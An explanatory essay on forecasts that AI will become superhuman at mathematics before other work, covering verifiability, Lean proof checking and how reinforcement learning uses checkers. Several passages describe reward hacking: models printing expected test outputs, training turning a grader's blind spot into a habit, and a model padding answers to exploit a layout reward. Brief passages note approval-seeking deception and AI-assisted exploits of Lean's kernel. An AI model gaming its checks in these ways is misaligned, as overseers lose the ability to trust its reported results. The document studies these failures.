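# Whether AI becomes superhuman at mathematics before other work, and what that means for capability forecasts

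## The claim, and the terms it uses

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to surpass people first in mathematics and a few similar fields, where a machine can check answers easily and exactly, and only later, perhaps by years, in open-ended work such as running a business. Events in 2026 supported this view. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. At the time, the best models still fell short of professional standards in much ordinary work.

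*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in the following days, offered two readings of the news. The first is that AI far beyond human ability may be terrifyingly close. The second is that the ability behind the proof may not reach much further than mathematics and coding, so a model that can settle the hardest problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. The forecasters' claim is closer to the second reading, but they expect the gap between these fields and other work to last for some years and then close.

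### Formal domains, proofs and training

A *formal domain* is a field whose rules determine whether an answer or a result is correct. Mathematics is one, and so is chess, where players who disagree about whether a position is checkmate can check the board against the rules. An *open-ended task* has no agreed and easy test of success. One example is a café owner's decision about whether to open a second branch. A year's takings would be some evidence of whether she chose well, but they also depend on the weather and on the rival across the street, and if she decides against the branch she will never learn what it would have earned. Plenty of work falls in between, such as programming, where a program can pass every test and still be too messy to maintain.

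A *checker* is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects an attempted answer. The strictest checker in mathematics is a *proof assistant*, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Alpöge and Claude used one called Lean.

Most mathematicians write *informal proofs*, in ordinary mathematical prose, for readers to check. Here is a very small one. An even number is twice some whole number. Take two even numbers, 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), so it is twice a whole number and therefore even. A *formal proof* is a proof in a proof assistant's own language, so that a computer can check it. In Lean the same fact takes two lines:

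```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (h : a = 2*m) (k : b = 2*n) : a + b = 2*(m + n) := by
  rw [h, k, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line states that, for natural numbers a, b, m and n, a + b is 2(m + n) if a is 2m (assumption h) and b is 2n (assumption k). The second line proves this in three rewriting steps, which replace a with 2m, replace b with 2n, and multiply out the bracket using Lean's built-in rule `Nat.mul_add`. The two sides now match, so Lean accepts the theorem without relying on anyone's opinion of the argument. If someone changes the right-hand side to 2(m × n), the same proof fails and Lean reports an error.

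People still have to check that the first line states the theorem they had in mind. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers of the Riemann proof confirmed that the statement in Lean matched the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra unproved assumptions.

*Formalisation* means translating an informal statement or proof into a proof assistant's language. It is laborious, and software now does some of it. For example, Nature reported that Math, Inc., a Californian start-up, used an automatic translator to speed up the formalisation of work for which Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal. AI can also produce new proofs. Avigad (2026) wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that by March 2026 it could prove research-level theorems "both formally and informally".

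Checking improves ability through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes attempts and a program then adjusts the model towards those that scored well. If a model tries 17 × 24 sixteen times, for example, and five attempts end in the right answer, 408, the training program compares each final answer with 408 and changes the model slightly, so that reasoning like that in the five correct attempts becomes more likely. It then does the same with a great many other problems. The method is only as good as its checker. A model trained to write code that passes tests may learn to recognise the tests and print the expected outputs. Scoring well without doing what the checker was meant to test is called *reward hacking*.

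*Transfer* means that training a model on some tasks makes it better at others it did not train on, as when practice at algebra makes it better at planning a budget. *Broad automation* means AI doing most white-collar work at least as well as the people now paid to do it.

### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made the case most fully in a post, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). He wrote it between July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and early October of that year. He thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s AI would be vastly superhuman in formal domains while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs. As a rough economic marker, growth in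 world output would stay below 10% a year. He called vastly superhuman mathematics "a serious possibility in the next 4–8 years", which is some way short of a prediction that it will happen. (About a year later he judged that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.)

Hilton used "vastly superhuman" to mean, roughly, that an AI given a mathematical problem could return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal version in, say, ten years. Ten years is 20,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year, so the AI would have to work about ten thousand times faster than the mathematician and also formalise the result. Hilton himself found the idea, once spelled out, "completely wild to comprehend".

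The definition covers every problem a mathematician could solve within ten years, so an AI that produces several spectacular proofs does not meet it if it fails on other problems of the same difficulty. An AI could meet it and still leave many famous conjectures open, because the definition does not require solving problems beyond that reach. It also does not cover deciding which problems are worth posing. One reader objected on this point, reporting that some mathematicians see new ideas about what to prove as the real bottleneck, and that these are much harder to verify.

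Hilton had three reasons for taking the possibility seriously. First, mathematics is checkable, and researchers had needed relatively little effort to get past human level in other domains where automatic feedback is easy to obtain, such as board games and video games. Second, AI had gone from struggling with primary-school sums to an Olympiad gold in four years. Third, he thought the missing pieces would take little effort to build. A model cannot get far beyond people by training on a fixed set of problems they have already solved, so it needs new problems and some way of marking its answers to them. Hilton therefore wanted problems to be generated automatically, with enough variety to cover the mathematics people care about and fine enough steps in difficulty to make a good curriculum. He also wanted translation from informal to formal mathematics that was reliable enough to keep reward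 hacking down. Neither seemed far beyond the language models of 2025. He expected fairly steady progress, with occasional breakthroughs or slowdowns lasting a year or two, and no sudden jump once both pieces were in place.

He doubted that AI would automate more than a few per cent of the rest of the economy by 2033. AI had been less impressive at managing a small business than at mathematics. It had improved at coding about as fast as at mathematics, or a little slower, but his impression was that most of the gain came from easily verified tasks. He thought companies would eventually find it worth paying for real-world feedback even where it is slow and expensive, but that building the means to collect it on a large scale might take years. He therefore estimated a lag of two to five years or more. He also made a crude check using revenue. AI companies were then earning about 0.01% of world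 output. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years. If the whole industry matched that growth twice in a row, its revenue would reach about 1% of world output by 2033.

In Hilton's scenario, AI transforms mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, but speeds up most experimental sciences much less, because a lack of proofs isn't what limits them. Ordinary life might still feel strange, since the labour market could be badly disrupted even with economic growth below 10%. The whole period might last only a few years.

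Hilton attached a large condition to all of this by deliberately leaving out the feedback that would follow if AI took over AI research, with each generation of models helping to build a better one. He also left out catastrophe and a coordinated slowdown. He called the feedback a very salient possibility on the same timescale. But if it produced an explosion of ability, superhuman mathematics would be unsurprising, and he wanted to show that AI could become superhuman at mathematics without it.

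### The argument in five premises

Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. A machine can check mathematical correctness cheaply and exactly.
2. Where a machine can do this, moderate research effort takes AI past human level.
3. Where it cannot, AI progresses more slowly.
4. Skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to other work enough to close the gap.
5. Automated AI research does not close the gap first.

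The first two premises together imply that AI will become superhuman at mathematics. With the third, they also imply that this will happen before AI becomes superhuman at most other work, though possibly by only a few months. The AI researcher Jason Wei has stated much the same idea as a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The argument also needs premises 4 and 5 to establish a gap of years, because transfer and automated research are the two obvious ways AI could quickly catch up in other work.

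Hilton argues for limited transfer, while granting a "significant possibility" that mathematical reasoning helps elsewhere. He thinks that as models move into specialist areas, they will depend more and more on finely tuned intuitions that are of little use outside them. Specialised mathematical talent seems to transfer little even in people, and machine learning generally transfers worse. He assumes premise 5 for the purposes of the forecast, without arguing for it, and one reader replied that the assumption "might be doing a lot of the work". That reader expected AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check to speed up AI research substantially, and thought that fully automating research engineering might make progress three times faster. The reader still accepted Hilton's conclusion, and accepted it more firmly if the comparison was with full automation of AI research instead of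 most white-collar jobs.

### Other versions of the claim

Several people have made similar claims, but they do not all mean the same thing. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made the case for superhuman AI mathematics in September 2025 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a gathering of prize-winners and young researchers. In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora wrote that sceptics tend to assume that human-made training data caps what AI can learn, or that results such as Gödel's theorem are an insurmountable barrier. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. He questioned both beliefs, pointing to models that generate new data for themselves. Harris (2025) reports in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* that Arora expected proof assistants to replace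 the people who now mark a model's answers. This is close to Hilton's first two premises. But Arora also considered creative work, which Hilton's definition omits, and guessed in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?* that AI will be good at making conjectures too. He expected mathematics to be the first subject affected, but his case did not depend on a long wait before the others.

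*A history of the future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025) came out some months before Hilton's post. In its scenario, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, solves one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, and little changes outside mathematics departments. AI masters programming before mathematics, because code is valuable, plentiful and often easy to test. Unlike Hilton, Rudolf includes automated AI research, from about 2028, but the gap between mathematics and other work remains. Progress has to wait for experiments that use a lot of computing power, and the automated researchers, though vastly superhuman at short tasks, do not seem vastly superhuman at judging what to investigate. Even after that, models are only about as good as people at long tasks with ambiguous measures of success, and people still make the strategic decisions. One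 reader thought superintelligence would follow less than a year after the point the scenario reaches in 2027–28.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the distinction within a single profession, software engineering. It reports first-hand cases of AI finishing programming jobs that would take people months or years, where the results were easy to verify. On this version of the claim, separating mathematics from all other work is too coarse, and the relevant distinction is how easily someone can check the particular task.

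*The Rising Sea*, a short story, describes the extreme case, in which AI reasoning never spreads beyond formal domains. Scientists facing climate collapse beg the AIs for help and receive an existence proof for cold fusion, with the practical applications left as an exercise. Hilton's gap is much smaller.

Others accept that mathematics comes first and take it as a warning. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI companies work on mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". He suggested that mathematicians may just be the first of many to be affected.

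The word "superhuman" also has more than one meaning. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do", which covers the whole job, including choosing problems. The prediction-market question *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* is instead about AI that can solve any written problem a team of Fields medallists can solve, and it counts only if this happens before artificial general intelligence (AGI). Traders at one point put the chance at 19%. The person who posed the question had until recently believed that this ability required general intelligence, which would mean mathematics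 could not come first, and until 2022 had been equally sure that explaining jokes required it.

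## What makes a task cheap and exact to check

The first premise, that a machine can check mathematics exactly and with little work, depends on answers being easier to check than to find. Filling in a sudoku can take half an hour, but checking it takes a minute, because you only have to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* also lists tasks where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people.

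People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Once someone has written the answer key for a mathematics contest, marking another entry takes almost no effort. The same is true of a programming exercise once someone has written a thorough set of tests.

### Wei's rule

In Wei's own wording, the ease of training is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

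- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** a check takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- **Graded reward:** the check can rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, a program that proposes solutions, tests them and builds on the best, works on problems like this. A computer can measure any proposed packing immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon earns a slightly better score. A proof can't be graded this way, because a single bad step makes it invalid. Wei suggests averaging passes and failures over many examples to get a graded score.

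Wei explains the rule by saying that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps with a lot of information in each. That is plausible, but "proportional" suggests a precision that his evidence doesn't support. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, researchers mostly chose tasks that were easy to check, and AI's success on them is weak evidence about how it would have done on the rest. Models also learned to write fluent prose, which has no exact check, by imitating human text.

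The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed much the same rule, but he allows for progress on tasks that nobody can verify. He expects that progress to depend on imitation, which he thinks is weaker, or on luck in how training generalises. His examples of verifiable things include mathematics, code and, more surprisingly, the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure viewing time exactly, and for millions of people at once. But a video that keeps people watching may still be bad, so viewing time is a noisy measure of quality even though it can be measured exactly.

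### Marking answers and reading proofs

The easiest way to check work in mathematics is to compare the final answer with a key. This takes a fraction of a second and is almost always right about whether the two match, but it ignores the reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A lucky guess also passes. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest that AI companies often use as a test, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries.

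A bigger limitation is that somebody must already know the answer. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls the answer key "privileged information" and points out that without it, checking a contest answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because a number alone gives the checker little to work with. Open problems have no answer key, so an answer of "true" to the Riemann hypothesis is useless without a proof.

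A person or a model can instead read an informal proof. This examines the reasoning and works for questions nobody has answered before, but it is slower. A referee may need months for a long paper, though a model can grade a proof in minutes. Both miss errors, often in steps that look routine. skybrian, who posts annotated links, quotes a recent case from a mathematician working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician gave two AI models, Fable and ChatGPT, some classic papers and had them write an exposition of a theory the project needed. He then passed it to Logos, the makers of a formalisation tool, who told him that one of the exposition's claims was false and had an explicit counterexample.

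A grader's small error rate may be acceptable for marking homework, but it does much more damage when correct answers are rare, as they are on hard problems. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, of which 100 are right, and a grader accepts every right attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the answers it accepts are right.

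In general, if a share *p* of the attempts is right and the grader accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The result depends on how *f* compares with *p*, so a grader that does well on easy problems can be useless on hard ones:

| Right attempts in 100,000 | Wrong attempts the grader accepts | Wrong answers that get through | Accepted answers that are right |
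|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | none | 0 | 100% |

Another grader with the same 1% error rate would cut the 999 wrong answers to about 10, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. Two copies of the same model will probably accept the same bad argument. An exact checker avoids this problem. If *f* is zero, everything the checker accepts is right, however rare right answers are. It can reject some correct work, which wastes effort but lets no wrong answers through.

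### Lean's kernel

Lean comes close to an exact checker because only a small part of its software has to be correct for its results to be correct. In the two-line proof about even numbers, the command `rw` works out the rewriting steps and produces a full record of every rule used and where it applies. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from Lean's rules and that the whole proves exactly the theorem on the first line. If `rw` has a bug, or an AI has written gibberish, the kernel should reject the result. A mathematician therefore has to trust the kernel, but not whoever or whatever found the proof. The check is usually quick, and most of the effort goes into writing the formal proof.

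The kernel can have bugs, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two serious ones. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel pass off any statement as a theorem, but did not affect the procedure that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The second bug did affect that procedure. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his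 report. A separate kernel called nanoda did not have this bug, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Then in September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text, and an AI model had again helped find it.

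An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to hit any of these flaws, since each took a strange construction to exploit. But a training process that rewards any proof Lean accepts is, in part, a search for such constructions. Lean's error rate is therefore close to zero for proofs written in good faith, but somewhat less certain for proofs from a system trained to get them accepted. Fast repairs and a second kernel reduce the risk, because an invalid proof then has to pass two different programs before anyone patches either.

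### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean's reference manual makes this match a condition of trusting any check. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone formalising it might write "natural numbers" and forget that Lean's include zero. The formal statement would then be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a model could "disprove" Fermat in one line without breaking any rule. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they make any conclusion provable. A theorem about every number that is smaller than itself is true whatever it claims, because no such number exists.

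A proof can also rely on an extra assumption. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but a reader could miss a false one. In a 2023 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Jason Yuen declared a false axiom and named it after a standard one, `propext`, with one letter swapped for a lookalike. He then used it to prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

Lean's Comparator tool deals with much of this. A person writes a challenge file containing the statement, with the word `sorry` where the proof should go. The tool then checks that a submitted solution proves that statement using only axioms from a permitted list, and it can also run nanoda. An axiom whose name only looks like a permitted one fails, because the tool compares the exact characters. In a later discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute argued that challenge files should rely only on Mathlib, Lean's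 main library of mathematics, so that everyone can see what a proof has to achieve.

Somebody still has to read the challenge file. This is manageable for a famous problem, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. In the 2023 discussion, Rute assumed that if a proof as important as one of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the Lean community would work hard to check the statement as well as the proof. His example was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier project to formalise a difficult theorem in Lean, where people had discussed how to check the definitions. Nobody can check millions of machine-translated training statements that carefully. Errors do less damage there, though, because a model can still learn something from a valid proof of the wrong statement, unless the mistake has made the problem trivial.

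The same limit applies to software. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes bugs in a file-compression program that its makers had proved correct in Lean. One bug was in the part that reads archives. Another was in Lean's own runtime, the code that runs Lean programs, and a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. The theorems were true, but they did not rule out these failures.

### Wentworth's argument

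John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people generalize too far from cases like sudoku, where checking a solution is easier than finding one. Many of them have in mind P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science which says roughly that some problems with easily checked solutions can't be solved quickly. But NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the lesson applies only to problems of that kind. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but checking whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

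Several readers thought the example unfair. One replied that a person who wants a program that halts can ask for one that obviously does and reject anything obscure. Another said that "verify" ought to mean checking a solution together with the evidence for it, so the programmer should supply a proof that the program halts. A third gave the example of producing a number with exactly two prime factors, which can be done by multiplying two primes. Checking the product alone requires factoring it, which is very hard if the primes are large, but someone who is also given the two primes can check it quickly.

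In a discussion of deception, a commenter argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Secure software is harder to certify than to write, because certification has to cover every possible attack. The reply was that a specific flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out, so one AI could find the flaws in another's work. Another reader objected that fixing flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. Leike is more hopeful in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, claiming that checking is easier than generating for academic research, including alignment research.

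Wentworth's general claim is right, but it matters little for mathematics. A formal proof is the evidence his critics wanted a solution to include, and anyone can reject an answer that lacks one. Business plans and security guarantees seldom come with comparable evidence.

### Which kinds of difficulty money can fix

Outside mathematics, people call work "hard to check" for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals where success is hard to confirm. The economist Robin Hanson's longer list, in Overcoming Bias' *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, includes slow feedback, poor measurement, dependence on values, and sources with a motive to deceive. For a forecast, it matters which of these problems a rich company could pay to remove.

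Money can pay for expensive checks, such as crash-testing a car or hiring specialists to go through a long report. It can often overcome noise too, by paying for more trials. A café owner who opens a single second branch cannot separate the effect of her decision from the effect of the weather, but a chain that opens 500 branches in randomly chosen towns can.

Money does less to reduce delay. A trial of the bison diet would still take years even with ten times as many people. Researchers could measure blood pressure after a month instead, but that might be the wrong thing to measure. Slow tasks can still be checked eventually. Nobody can check a strategy memo's predictions on the day it appears, but six months later some of them will have come true or failed.

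When people disagree about what counts as good, paying for more judges gives a better estimate of what judges like, which may not be what anyone needs. An alternative is to measure later effects. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a document on company culture, which is hard to assess by itself but whose effects might show up in profit. Measuring profit relies less on taste. It is slow and noisy, but a company can at least spend money on those problems.

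Deception is harder to solve by spending more on checking, because a model trained on its examiners' approval may get better at winning approval as well as at the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes an extreme case where the safety of a very powerful AI rests on arguments that no human can follow, so hiring more human readers would not help. Some tests are also too dangerous to run. The Institute note uses the example of a drug trial, which gives direct feedback but reveals a failure only after the patient has died. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but it may not predict what happens in a person.

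Ordinary business mostly doesn't have that last difficulty. The same note describes training an AI to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each step is riskier, but a reckless firm could get some feedback even from the last. Much commercial work seems hard to check mainly because checking is expensive, slow and noisy, though taste and deception also make it harder. This suggests that AI will lag in such work, but that investment could shorten the lag.

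### Four awkward cases

A task can be easy to check but hard to learn. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Verifying the factors of the product takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. A guess that is wrong in one digit fails as completely as a random one, so there is no partial progress to reward. Wei's averaging doesn't help, because the average of many failures is still zero. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a similar problem from a test of 12 models on reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. Wei's prediction covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which is an important restriction.

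A test suite makes code easy to check, but only for what the tests cover. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working. They can see whether the photos load but not whether the site has a security hole, and most wouldn't know to look for one.

In chess, a program can use the rules to check immediately whether a move is legal and whether the game is over. Checking whether a move in the middle of the game was the best one would, in most positions, mean following every possible continuation to the end, which is far more than any computer can do. The final result is some evidence, but players often win after a bad move. A program can, however, check a claimed checkmate in two moves by trying every reply.

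The worth of a conjecture is the hardest of these to check. Lean can check a proof of it, but whether it was worth proving depends on what mathematicians find interesting and what they later do with it, perhaps over decades. Ideas in AI research are easier to judge because, according to the Institute note, good ones eventually improve benchmark scores. Pure mathematics has no such score. Citations are a rough substitute, and a model trained to maximise them might just learn what is fashionable. The first premise therefore holds for proving theorems, but not for deciding which theorems are worth proving.

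## How a checker turns attempts into ability

The argument's second premise is that easy, exact checking lets moderate research effort take AI past human level. Because a checker doesn't solve problems itself, any gain comes from how people use its results. They can use them to search, by having a model try a problem many times and keeping an attempt that passes, or to train, by changing the model so that its attempts pass more often.

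Suppose a model solves a particular problem in a share *p* of its attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.001 and *k* is 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 will probably solve the problem if it gets a thousand tries and a checker picks out the success. Without the checker, nobody would know which of the thousand answers was right.

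Search needs many more attempts when *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small. If *p* is one in a million, the model needs a million attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success, and if *p* is zero, no number of attempts is enough. Training can raise *p*. An increase from 0.001 to 0.1 means that ten attempts give a 65% chance of success, which would have taken about 1,050 attempts before. The improvement may also help with similar problems, whereas a search has to start again on each one.

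### Attempt, filter, retrain

The simplest way to train a model with a checker is *expert iteration*. The model attempts each problem many times, and the checker filters out the failures. The model then learns to imitate the remaining attempts, much as it first learned to imitate human text. The improved model attempts the problems again and solves a few more, and the cycle repeats.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used one round of this while training a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They had already improved the model with reinforcement learning, but its solutions had become long and repetitive. So they kept its shortest correct solution to each problem, had the model cut the redundant passages, and trained the original model on the results. Its score on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 84.2% to 88.1%.

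Expert iteration copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened not to matter, and learns nothing from failures. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which rules replace strings of letters with shorter ones until one letter is left. They rewarded the model only for the final letter, but they could check every step. Under a version of expert iteration, the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. Reinforcement learning improved the model more slowly at first, but it later overtook expert iteration and produced far fewer invalid shortcuts.

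### Learning from failures too

The reinforcement learning in that comparison compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. For one problem, it works like this:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A program works out the group's average reward *m* and its standard deviation *s*, and gives each attempt an *advantage* of (*r* − *m*) / *s*.
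4. The program adjusts the model so that text from attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and text from attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A bigger advantage means a bigger adjustment.

If 2 attempts out of 8 are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Other results give:

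| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. Using the failures also helps remove bad steps. Suppose an invalid step appears in one of the two right attempts and in five of the six wrong ones. Expert iteration would copy it, because the checker accepted an attempt that contains it. When the failures are used too, the pushes on the step add up to roughly 1.73 − (5 × 0.58), or −1.2, so it becomes rarer. Abdulsalam and his co-authors explain their result this way.

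### Problems the model sometimes solves

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this is awkward because the model most needs to learn from problems just out of reach. If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.001, all eight attempts fail 99.2% of the time. The model learns just as rarely from a problem it gets right 99.9% of the time, because all eight attempts nearly always succeed. If *p* is 0.25, about nine groups in ten contain both successes and failures.

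The zero comes from comparing attempts only with each other. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead gave every wrong attempt a score of −1, so a group of eight failures still pushed the model away from what it had just tried. Training this way only on problems with no successes increased the number of hard problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. But a failure is less informative than a success, because it rules out only one of a vast number of paths without showing the model one that works.

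Training therefore needs both a checker and problems that the model solves some of the time. As the model improves, those problems become too easy, so somebody has to keep supplying harder ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets of different difficulty at an equal number of attempts. Medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results for all three models tested. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary collections of mathematics problems contain too many easy ones. About two-thirds of the problems in their collection needed only a short solution, and training on so many of these wasted computing power and stalled the model's progress.

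Partial credit sometimes helps a model start learning from problems it has never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions to it. In one family of puzzles, a small model solved nothing in 128 attempts at each, and training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then gave credit for each test case a program passed. Training on partial credit alone also stalled, but it made complete solutions just common enough to learn from. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. On a harder family, partial credit didn't help, and the model never solved a puzzle.

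The same team also tried starting with easier puzzles. Practice at matching colour patterns led to mastery of the target family, which also involved spotting patterns, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not. A good supply of problems therefore has to teach skills that the target problems need, as well as increase gradually in difficulty, which makes it harder to produce automatically.

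### How training breaks an inexact checker

Training can also turn a small flaw in a checker into a large one. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong, but one passes because it happens to hit a blind spot in the grader. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the model becomes more likely to do the same thing again. In a search, the flaw would have let through one bad answer, but training makes exploiting it a habit, which is how reward hacking starts. On problems the model can't solve correctly, this may be the only behaviour that ever earns a reward.

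It also means that a grader's error rate changes during training. A grader that accepts 1% of ordinary wrong answers may accept far more of them after training, because the model has been rewarded for producing the kinds of wrong answers that the grader accepts.

Tang and colleagues saw a mild case of this. Part of their reward was for layout, and one version of the rule required the model to mark off its reasoning but did not specify how a response should end. The model began adding endless garbled text after its answers, so responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule fixed the problem by giving credit only to responses that stopped properly after a marked-off answer.

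A looser checker can be hard to avoid. For easier problems, the same researchers used fixed rules to compare the model's answer with the answer key. Correct answers to harder problems could take several forms, so the researchers had a language model judge whether the two answers matched. This made the checker less exact on the harder problems, where mistaken acceptances do the most harm.

### Hilton's two missing ingredients

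*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes two missing ingredients. The first is a way to generate suitable problems, which Hilton thought the language models of 2025 might be able to do with careful prompting or some extra training. The second is translation into formal language, so that problems can be checked without inviting reward hacking. He saw this as basically a coding problem. He wanted the system to use both informal and formal mathematics, because he could not see how purely informal checking would scale, or how a purely formal system would capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting.

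He thought neither ingredient explained much of what AI could already do in 2025, but he expected both to matter more as AI approached and passed human level.

Existing systems supply parts of both. Sun and colleagues generate programming puzzles from templates with adjustable difficulty. They also make new Lean problems in algebra, number theory, inequalities and geometry from existing ones by renaming variables, rearranging the algebra and combining pieces. This produces plenty of exercises at a range of levels, but each variant is meant to test the same skill as the original. The result is closer to end-of-chapter textbook exercises than to the wide coverage of mathematics that Hilton had in mind.

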